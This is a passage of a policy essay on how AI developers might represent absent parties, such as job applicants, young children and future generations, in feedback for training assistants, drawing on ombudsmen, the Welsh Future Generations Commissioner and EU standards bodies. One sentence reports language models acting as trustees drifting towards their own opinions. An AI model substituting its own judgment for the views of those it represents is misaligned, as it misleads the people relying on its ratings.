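Unlike a guardian ad litem, who takes part in a case before the judge decides it, an ombudsman usually starts work after a decision has been made and somebody complains. Sweden created the first such office in 1809 to check on royal officials, and many other countries copied the idea after Denmark adopted it in the 1950s. Ombudsmen are independent of the bodies they investigate and charge complainants nothing, but most can only recommend a remedy.

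### From a complaint to a published report

Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, established in 1967, takes complaints from people who believe a government department's mistakes have caused them an injustice. They normally complain to the department first and then, through a member of Parliament, to the ombudsman. The ombudsman's staff check that the complaint falls within their powers, read the department's files and question its officials. If they uphold the complaint, they may recommend an apology, compensation or a change in procedure. If the department refuses, the ombudsman can report this to Parliament, and politicians and journalists can then put pressure on the department.

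Governments sometimes reject an ombudsman's recommendations. In March 2024 the ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had failed to tell women born in the 1950s promptly that their state pension age was rising, and proposed payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. That December the government accepted that the department had been at fault and apologised, but refused to pay.

The job applicant could use a procedure like this if she knew about the summary. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union generally entitles her to ask the employer for the information it holds about her, so she might find the words "two-year gap, possible concern" and complain about them. But she would need a reason to ask, and most applicants who get no interview assume that somebody else was better.

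British rules let a relative or another suitable person complain for someone who can't. For the four-year-old, that person would probably be a parent, and a parent who complains about custody advice may mainly object to having lost. The child could complain at eighteen, but by then the developer would have replaced the assistant many times.

People born after 2100 can't complain about the sea wall until it is too late to build a different one. Some ombudsmen can investigate without a complaint, as the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales has been able to since 2019. This helps when harm has already happened but nobody has reported it. The advice about the sea wall has so far only made harm more likely, so an investigator would have to judge a forecast.

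No AI developer appears to have an ombudsman who investigates complaints from non-users about its assistant's answers. The closest working example may be the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020 to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. A trust funds the board, whose rulings on particular posts bind Meta, but its policy advice doesn't. However, the board deals with posts and takes appeals from people with accounts. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach of the Act, but an assistant can summarize someone harshly without breaking any rule. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested that the UK government look into creating an ombudsman for people harmed by AI.

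### Turning upheld complaints into comparisons

If a developer had an ombudsman, it could use upheld complaints in training. Suppose the ombudsman agrees that the applicant's summary was unfair and obtains the employer's request and the answer. Someone at the company writes a better answer, perhaps one that gives the dates of the gap without comment, and the ombudsman confirms that it would have addressed the complaint. The developer then records the two answers as a comparison, with the better one marked as preferred, so the applicant's set of comparisons, $D_i$ in the training loss, is no longer empty.

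An upheld complaint would change little if it were added to the feedback as a single comparison. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 raters chose the summary that flags the gap. One more comparison would raise the fairer summary's share from 5 per cent to about 6, and a tie would take 90. But the ombudsman has investigated the case, so the finding deserves more weight than a choice a rater made in a few minutes. The developer could use the finding to correct the instructions that led 95 raters to choose the less fair summary. It could also add the case to the tests that every new version of the assistant must pass, in case later training brings the fault back.

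Complaints are also a poor guide to how much harm each group suffers. Let $H_g$ be the number of people in group $g$ whom the assistant's answers harm, $s_g$ the share of them who find out, $c_g$ the share of those who complain, and $u_g$ the share of complaints that the ombudsman upholds. The expected number of upheld complaints is

$$C_g = H_g\,s_g\,c_g\,u_g$$

Suppose the assistant harms 10,000 users and 10,000 job applicants. Every user sees the harmful answer, but only one applicant in 100 does. If a tenth of those who see it complain, and the ombudsman upholds half the complaints, users supply 500 new comparisons and applicants supply five. Training on these would mostly make the assistant more careful with its users, who were already better represented.

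The developer could adapt the weighting used in the Texas foster-care study and count each complaint in inverse proportion to its chance of arising. An upheld complaint from a user would then represent 20 people, and one from an applicant 2,000. But nobody knows how many applicants see their summaries. If the true figure is one in 50, the applicants' complaints would count for twice as much as they should. For people born after 2100, $s_g$ is zero at the time of training, so there are no complaints to weight.

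Upheld complaints also bias training in one direction. If the developer trains only on those from applicants, the assistant may learn to hide every gap, even where the job requires recent practice. Rejected complaints can help correct this, because the ombudsman has examined the answers they concern and found them acceptable.

An ombudsman who could investigate without a complaint would get better data by taking a random sample of summaries. If 30 of 1,000 proved unfair, the ombudsman could estimate the rate at 3 per cent, give or take about one percentage point, and turn all 30 into comparisons. No applicant would have to discover that their summary was unfair. The developer would need to remove personal details from the summaries, and the ombudsman would need a written standard of fairness.

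### A guardian who needs no complaint

Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who looks after the interests of people not yet born and doesn't need a complaint to act. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, public bodies must try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. This duty applies to 55 bodies, including the Welsh ministers, councils and health boards, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament (Minnis, 2026). Each body must publish objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal one, and take account of five "ways of working", which include thinking about the long term and preventing problems before they occur.

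The Act also created the Future Generations Commissioner, whose general duty is to promote sustainable development by acting as a guardian of the interests of future generations, and to monitor how far public bodies are meeting their objectives. This is close to the arrangement Goodin prefers for the distant future.

Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker took over on 1 March 2023. The term is long enough for a Commissioner to outlast the government that appointed them. Walker took office under Labour and now advises a government led by Plaid Cymru.

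Public bodies must take "all reasonable steps" to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, but the Act lets them choose another course, or refuse if they are satisfied that they have good reason. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's inquiry into the Act's first ten years, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), that bodies had to respond to his recommendations after a formal review but not to carry them out.

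The power to conduct such a review, under section 20 of the Act, is the Commissioner's strongest. Public bodies must take part and supply evidence. Howe used it twice, to examine public procurement in 2020 and the Welsh Government's use of the Act in 2022. Walker announced another review, on energy, in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). He launched it in November, after a summer of consultation about its scope.

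It is unclear how much Howe's reviews changed. In a written answer on the website of the Senedd (2026), a minister said that the procurement review helped bring about a new legal duty on socially responsible procurement in 2023, and that the review of the government led to an internal improvement plan. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the inquiry that it could not tell whether the reviews had led to any change. Both accounts may be right, since a government can adopt a new plan and still make much the same decisions. Howe also said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act.

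Walker chose energy partly because people often write to him about it. He had told a hearing in February that he wanted a subject that mattered to the people of Wales (Senedd, *Equality and Social Justice Committee*, 2026). His office also planned to consult the public before settling the scope, a practice he had learned from the Public Services Ombudsman. But a problem that will mostly affect people born after 2100 may produce no letters, because those people are not alive to write them.

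The same difficulty affects how the Commissioner measures success. At the hearing, one of Walker's main examples was that four more public bodies had adopted the real living wage, a voluntary rate of pay above the legal minimum, which he had urged all of them to adopt. He reasons that low pay contributes to long-term poverty, and the Act covers the well-being of people alive now as well as later generations. But while workers can tell the Commissioner that a pay rise has helped them, he can't ask people born after 2100 whether they would have put it first.

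The foreword to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is written in the voice of Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old from 2050, who thanks the people of today: "Because you were bold, the air is clean." In Saward's terms, she is a description of a future child, and no actual child can yet reject that description. Her gratitude isn't evidence that the office is doing a good job, though it may encourage readers.

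### The road across the Gwent Levels

The contested decision to reject a motorway south of Newport shows how hard it can be to trace a Commissioner's influence. Emily Price recounts the decision in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. The Labour government had planned the 14-mile, six-lane road to relieve congestion on the M4. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, an area of protected wildlife. The inspector who led the public inquiry concluded that the road was in the public interest and that the environmental objections were overstated. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it anyway in June 2019. By then the government had spent more than £100 million on the project, and its estimated cost had passed £1.6 billion. Drakeford judged that the damage to wildlife would be irreversible.

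Howe had argued that the road was incompatible with the Act. Walker now says that the Act helped protect the habitats and spare future generations a huge cost. Howe's side won, but it isn't certain that the Commissioner or the Act caused that outcome. The Commissioner acknowledges on the office's website that the Commissioner can't intervene in planning decisions. The inspector had not accepted the environmental case, and Drakeford might have rejected the road because of its cost even without the Act. The Act also applied to him, so it could have influenced him even without a Commissioner. Howe and other witnesses told the Senedd inquiry that it is difficult to establish that the Act caused a particular decision.

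In October 2026 Walker urged the new government not to "take Wales backwards" by returning to the idea of a relief road. In June the deputy transport minister had already ruled out reviving the old plan, so the fact that it has not been revived is little evidence of whether the warning had an effect.

### Ten years of encouragement

Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), published in March, reports the committee's finding that progress had been slow and mixed. The committee quoted the Auditor General for Wales, who thought the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning but had found public bodies that gave it little or no explicit consideration. Few of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in the inquiry had heard of the Act. They liked its aims once somebody explained them, but many felt that public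 bodies ignored their views.

Several witnesses complained that the Act lacks effective enforcement. Environmental groups said that nobody had used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision. A possible exception is a seaweed farm that, according to Price in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, relied on the Act in its successful appeal against a short-term licence. Caer Smyth, a legal academic, told the committee that courts could probably enforce parts of the Act, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties govern how a body reaches a decision, so a council that had properly considered the next century could still choose the cheaper sea wall.

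The Commissioner also has little money. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, which is about 5p for every £1,000. The office used to save for formal reviews, which cost extra, but Walker said a change in accounting rules had stopped him from holding reserves. The committee called the result unacceptable and warned that ministers' control of the budget could threaten the Commissioner's independence and candour. Rossiter of the Institute of Welsh Affairs suggests in *Progress, challenges and unleashing transformative potential* that the office receive a fixed percentage of the Welsh budget.

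Walker told the February hearing that the office had raised £2.9 million from other sources over nine years, much of it from organisations that sponsor places on a leadership course for young people. The sponsors include the Welsh Government, Public Health Wales and the environmental regulator, all of which the Commissioner monitors. He said the income paid for extra work and did not distract from the office's main job. But the arrangement gives the Commissioner a reason to stay on good terms with those bodies.

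The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges to decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. This power would make the Commissioner more like the guardian Stone wanted for rivers. The committee also proposed moving the power to appoint and fund the Commissioner from ministers to the Senedd, in time for Walker's successor.

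### The case against giving the Commissioner more power

Witnesses were fairly evenly divided over enforcement, and some of those who knew the Act best preferred to keep relying on persuasion. Jane Davidson, the former minister who first championed it, opposed penalties and thought the Commissioner should make more use of section 20. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said the government had deliberately chosen not to give people rights they could enforce against public bodies.

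They mainly argue that a threat changes what people are willing to do and say. A health board that wants the Commissioner's help with a long-term budget has to reveal how little it spends on prevention. If the Commissioner could use that information in court, the board's lawyers might advise it to reveal less. Public bodies might also focus on producing documents that would survive a legal challenge. Climate Cymru told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the Act already leads to box-ticking, and stricter enforcement could encourage more of it.

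Demand for the Commissioner's advice suggests that public bodies find it useful. The office gave 825 pieces of advice and support in the first three quarters of 2025–26, compared with 540 in the whole of the previous year. By July 2026, 50 public bodies had replied to the 50 recommendations in Walker's 2025 report, according to *Cymru Can*, the Commissioner's briefing for the new government. They had adopted 22 per cent of the recommendations and accepted a further 30 per cent. They had accepted many of the rest only "in principle", which commits them to little.

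The briefing also says that 86 per cent "of people" had a positive impression of the office. Walker had told the Senedd in February that the survey covered stakeholders whom the office or its consultants could reach, not the general public. The survey shows that people who deal with the Commissioner mostly like the office, which gives some support to the friendly approach, though a guardian may sometimes have to be less popular with the organisations that need correcting.

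After ten years, the argument for relying on encouragement alone looks weaker than it did at the start. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, told the committee that advice was important while public bodies were learning their duties but that this must now change. Howe suggested letting the Commissioner go to court only when a body failed to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. Bodies could then still ask for advice without much fear of a lawsuit, but ignoring a formal investigation could lead to court action.

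### The new government and artificial intelligence

Plaid Cymru, whose manifesto promised to review the Act with the Commissioner, formed a government after the May 2026 election. Groves's *New minister for social justice and equality sets out priorities* reports that Sioned Williams, who had sat on the committee that produced the March report, became Deputy First Minister and social justice minister. In the previous government, the social justice minister was mainly responsible for the Act.

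Walker (2026), in *A Warning from the Future*, welcomed the new government's early commitments on food, nature and Welsh ownership of renewable energy, some of which matched his recommendations. The government published its full programme on 22 September (Groves, *Wales’ government will be ‘unwavering and unapologetic in standing up for Wales’*). The government doesn't appear to have introduced legislation to change the Commissioner's powers. The committee had asked for a review's draft findings by June 2027, so the government still has time to act.

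AI is one of Walker's areas of focus, but it has received less attention than food. Heledd Morgan, one of his directors, told the February hearing that the office had limited capacity and that public bodies were more eager to work on food. Her team had mainly brought people together and advised on guidance for public servants. It had also recommended that the government devote specific resources to AI, and the government has since set up an Office for Artificial Intelligence.

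In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance was in place. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that 66 per cent of people polled for the Commissioner were concerned about the centres' use of water, energy and other natural resources. The government did not agree to a pause, replying that existing rules already provided robust checks and that it would set out the principles of a planning policy before the end of the year.

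This work concerns the effects of AI infrastructure and public bodies' use of AI. The Commissioner has no powers over how a company trains an assistant. If an engineer at a Welsh council asked an assistant about a sea wall, the Act would apply to the council's decision but not to the company that trained the assistant.

### How Israel and Hungary lost their guardians

Supporters of the Welsh model also cite Israel's Commission for Future Generations, which was more powerful. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created it in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to run it. He could demand information from government bodies, give his opinion on bills, and delay legislation by asking for time to prepare that opinion. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't appoint a successor, and it later abolished the commission. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop cited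 the case to the Senedd committee as a warning against making a Commissioner too powerful.

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. Unlike the Welsh Commissioner, he investigated complaints from the public, mostly about the environment. Someone who objected to a polluting plant near their home could trigger an investigation that also protected whoever would live there in fifty years. But complaints protected future residents only where present residents wanted the same thing. Residents who wanted a cheap sea wall would have had no reason to complain about one, even if it would not protect later residents.

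Under a new constitution, Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights from the start of 2012. The guardian of future generations became one of the Commissioner's deputies, with much less power to act alone. Hungary still has a named person for the job, but that person now works under a Commissioner with many other responsibilities.

These cases fit the theory that strong guardians provoke the politicians who can remove them, but they don't establish it. Hungary reorganised all its ombudsmen at once. Zurich's animal lawyer had little power and lost the post by accident. The Welsh office has lasted a decade with weak powers, but an office can also survive because it rarely obstructs anyone.

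### A guardian inside an AI developer

A developer that wanted to learn from these offices would need to treat applicants and people born after 2100 differently. An ombudsman could handle applicants' complaints and examine random samples of summaries. A guardian for people born after 2100 would need to see rating instructions and draft rules before they took effect, because nobody would complain later. Combining the jobs would cost less, but complaints come from identifiable people and have deadlines, so they would probably crowd out the long-term work. If one person did both jobs, the developer could reserve part of their time for questions that nobody has complained about.

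The developer could also copy the Welsh duty to respond and make it more demanding. Suppose the guardian recommends that any advice on a sea wall state how long each design will last. The team that writes the rating instructions would have 30 days to publish either the new wording or its reasons for refusing. "Accepted in principle" would count as a refusal until the wording changed. The Welsh experience suggests that most teams would reply, and that the guardian would have to keep checking whether they had done what they said.

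A power to delay the release of a new model would get more attention, but the Israeli case shows the risk that the managers whose release the guardian delayed might also be able to abolish the role. A less provocative arrangement would send unresolved objections to an outside panel with a fixed deadline to answer, so that the guardian could force a decision but not block the release indefinitely. The developer would also have to set aside money for investigations in advance. Otherwise the guardian could have the power to investigate but, like Walker, struggle to pay for it.

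A developer could test a guardian's effect by random assignment, as it could with a representative among the raters. If it had 40 draft rules, it could send a random 20 to the guardian and finalise the other 20 without advice. Reviewers who didn't know which rules the guardian had seen could then count how many in each set protected people outside the conversation. If 15 of the guardian's 20 did, compared with 8 of the others, the developer would have better evidence of the guardian's effect than Wales has been able to gather about its commissioner in ten years. It could then send the other 20 to the guardian as well.

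## How representatives would be chosen and held to account

A test like that would show whether a guardian changes the rules, but not whether the developer had chosen the right person. Burke's voters could remove him if they had chosen badly, but the job applicant, the four-year-old and people born after 2100 will probably never learn who spoke for them. The selection method therefore has to prevent mistakes that voters could otherwise correct later, and somebody else has to correct the rest.

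### Five ways of choosing

A developer could appoint the representative itself, or leave the choice to organisations, a substitute electorate, a lottery or a public authority. The ratings in the table are rough, and the details of a scheme could change them.

| Who chooses | Independence from the developer | Knowledge of the party | Likeness to the party | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
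| The developer | Low | The developer can test for it | Possible for applicants | Low |
| Organisations that work with the party | Fairly high | Usually high | Varies | Depends on who funds them |
| A proxy electorate | High | Depends on the voters | Usually low | Medium; an organised group could win the vote |
| A lottery | High if an outsider runs it | Personal experience, little expertise | High for applicants | High until the draw |
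| A court, regulator or legislature | High | Depends on the appointee | Usually low | Medium; politics can intrude |

Most developers would probably appoint representatives themselves. In 74 of the 80 AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project leaders chose who took part, often based on assumptions about people's backgrounds. Only six projects worked through established relationships with the groups concerned. None let participants discuss early on what their role should be. A developer that recruits this way will tend to find people who are easy to reach and work with.

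One advantage of appointment by the developer is that it can test candidates first. It could show 30 candidates 50 pairs of CV summaries and ask them to predict which summary in each pair job applicants preferred. The predictions must be scored against the applicants' own choices, because if staff supply the answers, the developer will hire people who agree with its staff. The winner also needs a second test, because a high score can come from luck. Even if every candidate had a long-run accuracy of 68 per cent, the best of the 30 scores would probably be about 80 per cent.

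A lottery is hard to rig, because nobody can lobby a representative before the draw. It works well for applicants if the panel is large enough. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants with a gap in their CV spent it caring for a relative. A panel of 12 drawn at random has only a 1 per cent chance of including none of them, compared with 70 per cent for a single representative. But the same panel has a 54 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants. Coyne adds that a randomly chosen group can plausibly have authority over other people, but that most of us recoil from giving much authority to one randomly chosen person.

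Job applicants chosen by lottery know what it is like to look for work, but few know how employers read CVs. They would need briefing, and whoever briefed them could influence them. People can also refuse to serve. If only one in ten accepts, the panel will resemble applicants with free time more than applicants in general. A lottery would work only for applicants, because the other two absent parties could not serve.

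A court, regulator or legislature could appoint a representative whom the developer couldn't dismiss. But governments have their own interests, especially when they use the same assistants, and the dispute over Welsh ministers' power to appoint and fund the Future Generations Commissioner shows that a representative who is independent of the developer could still depend on the government. A public authority's power is also limited to its territory. A representative appointed by a British regulator would have no obvious claim to speak for children in Brazil, though the developer might use the resulting ratings there.

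### Electing representatives through proxies

Applicants could vote for their own representatives, but someone else would have to vote on behalf of people who can't. In 1996 the British political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed a proxy electorate for future generations. Members of the environmental sustainability lobby would elect deputies from among themselves to sit in parliament. These deputies would answer to voters who already care about the long term, and could lose their seats if they conceded too easily.

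Dobson's scheme gives one movement a vote that nobody else has, so somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Its members also have their own causes. For example, they might want the city to let the coast return to salt marsh, while the people living there in 2150 might have preferred a wall.

The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli, in *Giving a Voice to Posterity* (2005), would instead give every voter two votes, one for ordinary representatives and one for a few seats reserved for future people. This treats living voters equally, but the residents who would pay for the stronger sea wall would then help choose who speaks for the people it would protect. Many voters might also give both votes to the same party.

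In both schemes, the deputies answer to the proxies. If the proxies are wrong about what future people need, they will re-elect a deputy who makes the same mistake.

Ekeli's *Constitutional Experiments* (2009) avoids the question of who should vote by proposing that a third of legislators be able to delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it, if the bill could seriously harm future people. A developer could adapt this rule by keeping a comparison out of training and sending it to an outside panel whenever at least a third of the raters thought the winning answer hid a serious danger to later generations. The objectors would not need a majority to get the answer reviewed. If 28 per cent of the rater pool would object to an answer, a group of nine raters would trigger the rule about 48 per cent of the time. However, the rule does nothing if hardly any living rater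 notices the danger.

A proxy electorate suits the four-year-old better than it suits people born after 2100. Adults who were small when their parents separated have been in a similar position and no longer have a stake in the outcome. They could elect the child's representative after reading how each candidate would judge a few sample custody questions. Parents would make a worse electorate, because many are, or might one day be, on one side of a custody dispute.

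### Consumer groups and trade unions in European AI standards

The European Union has long paid organisations to speak for people who rarely attend technical meetings, and these organisations now take part in writing AI standards. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an EU-approved standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21.

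Four bodies have a recognised role in this work. ANEC represents consumers, ETUC workers, ECOS the environment and SBS small businesses. Officials call them Annex III organisations, after the part of an EU regulation that sets the conditions they must meet. ANEC, for example, must be independent of industry and have a mandate from national consumer organisations in at least two-thirds of member states, so the companies that will have to follow the standards don't choose it.

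These bodies can contribute to standards but can't vote on them. CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, explains that they are observers on the committees, though their experts have the same rights as everyone else's in the smaller groups that draft the text. National standards bodies do the voting. An Annex III organisation can file a formal Opinion for or against a draft. Voters can read the Opinion while the ballot is open, but it doesn't count towards the result. In its own part of the slides, ETUC calls this right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and reports using it very little. ETUC could also try to win votes inside the national bodies, but it doesn't have enough experts to send one to each of the 34.

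According to figures the European Commission gave in February 2026, it provides an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC in operating grants, and €1.65 million to SBS for specific projects. The total of about €4.2 million covers all the bodies' work on standards, from protective gloves to wind turbines. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing this work and about 14 to 17 experts on committees. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it can afford to stay for several years. A company can recover the cost of attending by selling products that meet the standard, which a trade union can't do. ANEC found other money for its work on AI. According to its *Ongoing and past projects*, the philanthropic European AI & Society Fund paid for a task force of nine consumer experts.

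Some of these bodies have gained influential positions. SBS chairs the group drafting standards on risk management and quality management, ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. According to the Commission, ECOS mostly monitors the work without joining the technical discussions. ECOS is therefore the least active of the four, although its concerns come closest to those of people born after 2100, who are the least able to speak for themselves. The other three have access, but their positions are not evidence that the standards protect anyone better as a result.

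The bodies' rights also depended on the timetable. By October 2025 the standards were late, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a small group of already active experts should finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC also allowed a draft to skip its final vote if an earlier public vote had gone well. An Annex III organisation can file an Opinion at either vote, so skipping the last one removes one of its two opportunities. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the four bodies about the drafting group. A developer that gave absent parties' representatives a right to comment before each release could weaken that right in the same way by changing its release process, unless the right applied to the release decision rather than to a particular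 step.

None of the four bodies fits the three test cases well. ETUC joins only projects that directly affect workers and their conditions, and an unemployed applicant may not belong to a union. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, isn't one of the four, though ETUC reports that it attended the committee's meeting in November 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute has explored widening the categories of organisations with a right to take part and receive funding. It has also explored grants for individual experts, including for places in national delegations, which hold the votes.

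BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, thinks better representation isn't enough. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends that standards not define ethical values or fundamental rights at all. The equivalent in feedback would be not to let raters or representatives decide some questions. For example, they should not vote on whether an assistant may help an employer discriminate.

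### When two organisations claim the same group

A trade union and a charity for unemployed people could both claim to speak for job applicants. A developer choosing between them would be tempted to pick the less demanding one. The EU recognises one body for each interest and requires broad national support, which takes that choice away from companies. But this approach favours established organisations, and a group without national organisations in most countries can't qualify.

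A developer could fix applicants' total share of seats in advance, so that recognising both the charity and the union would not give applicants extra influence. Suppose applicants' representatives hold ten seats among 100 raters, however many organisations there are. Dividing the ten equally would reward impostors, since an employers' association could found an "applicants' forum" and collect a third of them. Dividing them by support among applicants would be safer. To measure that support, the charity and the union could rate the same 400 pairs of summaries. If they disagreed on 60, an outside reviewer could show those 60 to applicants. If most applicants sided with the charity on 40 and with the union on 20, the charity would get two-thirds of the seats.

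Sometimes the two organisations disagree because they have different members. If one speaks for people who left work to care for relatives and the other for people whose factory closed, each should have its own seats, and neither should claim to represent everyone with an employment gap. The reviewer should also report the applicants' answers by subgroup, so that a large faction can't take all the seats.

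A developer cannot ask four-year-olds which children's charity they support. The adults who might vote on their behalf could choose one, though the result would be less certain. When there is no support to measure, as with people born after 2100, the developer should let rival organisations argue before the raters and challenge each other's claims, but not act as raters themselves.

### When the wronged party can't complain

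If the child's representative does a poor job, the child can't complain about the ratings, withhold the representative's pay or demand a replacement. In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein discusses a similar problem, which is that people with little power usually can't punish powerful organisations that fail in their obligations. Her second-best solution is "surrogate accountability", in which a third party punishes the organisation on their behalf.

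Accountability needs a standard, information about what the person did, and a sanction. A surrogate can help with all three. In the custody case, the standard might be to favour answers in which the AI considers the child's routine and asks about violence. An outside panel of family lawyers, child psychologists and adults whose parents separated could read a sample of the representative's ratings each year. The panel could dismiss a representative who kept preferring answers that ignored the child. It would also need some power over the developer, such as the right to publish ratings the developer had ignored, because even a good representative can achieve nothing if nobody acts on their ratings.

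Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability is usually worse than the ordinary kind. Surrogates may apply their own standards or lose interest when a subject is out of the news, and the people they act for can't sanction them either. A charity with a seat on the panel might protect a representative it nominated. A second panel to watch this one would have the same problem. It would help more to give the seats to organisations with different interests and to publish enough for outsiders to criticise both the panel and the representative. Applicants need a surrogate less, because some of them can sit on the panel themselves.

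### The failure each safeguard prevents

Having representatives publish a few lines of reasons for each class of comparisons would make it easier to notice when they drift towards their own opinions, as the language models acting as trustees did. Reasons can be rationalisations, though, so the panel should check them against the ratings. If a representative claims to value the child's routine but prefers the answer that ignores it in half of the comparisons, they should have to explain the inconsistency.

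Fixed terms stop a developer from dismissing a representative over an unwelcome rating. Limiting each representative to one term, perhaps of four years, also removes the temptation to please whoever would decide on renewal. But a poor representative may then stay for years, so the panel needs the power to remove one for stated reasons, much as a court can discharge a guardian.

Protected funding prevents the developer from keeping the post but underfunding it. ETUC chooses committees partly by what it can afford, which shows how a tight budget can determine whose interests get attention. If several developers paid for whole terms in advance through a common fund, no one developer could threaten the funding, although they might still share an interest in keeping it small.

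Conflict-of-interest rules prevent someone from speaking for one party while another pays them. JTC 21 lacks full disclosure. Its online platform records which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, so the Commission has no official statistics on how many work for industry. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a very different count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, in which 55 per cent of 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society.

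The two counts may cover different people, or the same people in different categories, since self-employed consultants could describe themselves as independent. Nobody outside the committee can easily find out which. Representatives in the feedback process should therefore have to declare their employers, clients and investments, and the organisations that nominated them should declare their donors.

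Rival organisations that speak for the same party guard against a representative who settles for too little. Opponents will point out when a representative exaggerates, but only the rivals have a reason to object when one accepts a weak answer, as Du Bois accused Booker T. Washington of doing. The rivals might also want the post themselves.

Outside review prevents a developer from being the only judge of its own scheme. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, according to its case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025). This is surrogate accountability, since most of the people the standards will affect have never heard of JTC 21. Within five months, the Commission's reply put the funding figures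 and the missing data on affiliations on record. The inquiry was still open in May 2026, when the Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its detailed response in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). So far the review has produced information, which a surrogate needs, but no sanction.

### Auditing a representative

Published reasons and outside panels still leave people guessing what the absent party would have said. For applicants, a reviewer can find out by asking a random sample of them to judge summaries that the representative has already compared. The number of people required is

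$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 385$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, $e$ is the margin of error, here five percentage points, and $p$ is the share of applicants who prefer a given summary. Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so the reviewer uses one half, which gives the largest sample. If 60 per cent of the 385 prefer summary B, the share among all applicants is probably between 55 and 65 per cent. The result is almost the same whether there are a hundred thousand applicants or ten million.

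One comparison is weak evidence about a representative, so each applicant might judge 20, which would take perhaps 20 minutes. Suppose that in ten of the comparisons 80 per cent of applicants prefer the same summary, and in the other ten 60 per cent do. A representative who sided with the majority every time would match 70 per cent of applicants' individual choices, which is the highest score possible when applicants disagree this much.

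Two representatives could each side with the majority in 15 of the 20 comparisons. One who made all five mistakes on the close comparisons would match 65 per cent of applicants' choices, while one who made them all on the clear comparisons would match only 55 per cent. Counting how often a representative sides with the majority would hide this difference.

A sample of 385 people also can't make up for a small number of comparisons. A representative who gets 15 out of 20 right could have a long-run accuracy of anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent. The reviewer could instead spread the same 7,700 judgments over 400 comparisons, with about 19 applicants judging each. The margin of error for each comparison would be about 22 points, but the average across all 400 would be a much better guide to the representative's work.

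Even a large sample leaves other problems. If a fifth of the 385 had been caring for relatives, the margin for those 77 people would be about 11 points. The formula also assumes that everyone in the random sample replies. Suppose only 30 per cent do, and 60 per cent of them prefer summary B, while 45 per cent of the others would have. The true figure is then 49.5 per cent, well outside the stated margin around 60 per cent. The reviewer would get a better answer by spending money on reminders and payments than by inviting more people, most of whom wouldn't reply.

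A trustee might object that applicants would choose differently if they knew how employers react to missing dates. The reviewer can test this by showing the trustee's published reasons to a random half of the sample before they choose. The trustee has a defence if the applicants who read the reasons move towards the trustee's choice, but otherwise is overruling people who have heard the argument.

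The panel should set a pass mark before the audit, and the representative shouldn't know which comparisons the reviewer will use. The whole exercise would take about 130 hours of applicants' time. A developer that can arrange this should also use the applicants' answers directly in training. The representative would then be useful mainly for the many thousands of comparisons that no applicant has time to judge, and the audit would help the developer decide how far to trust the representative's judgments on those.

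For the four-year-old, the reviewer could show two pieces of custody advice to 385 adults whose parents separated when they were about that age, and ask which they now wish their own parents had followed. Their answers would be evidence about the child's interests, but weaker evidence than the applicants' answers. Most adults remember little from before the age of four. These adults also grew up when different custody arrangements were common, and each experienced only one. Some may defend the way they were raised.

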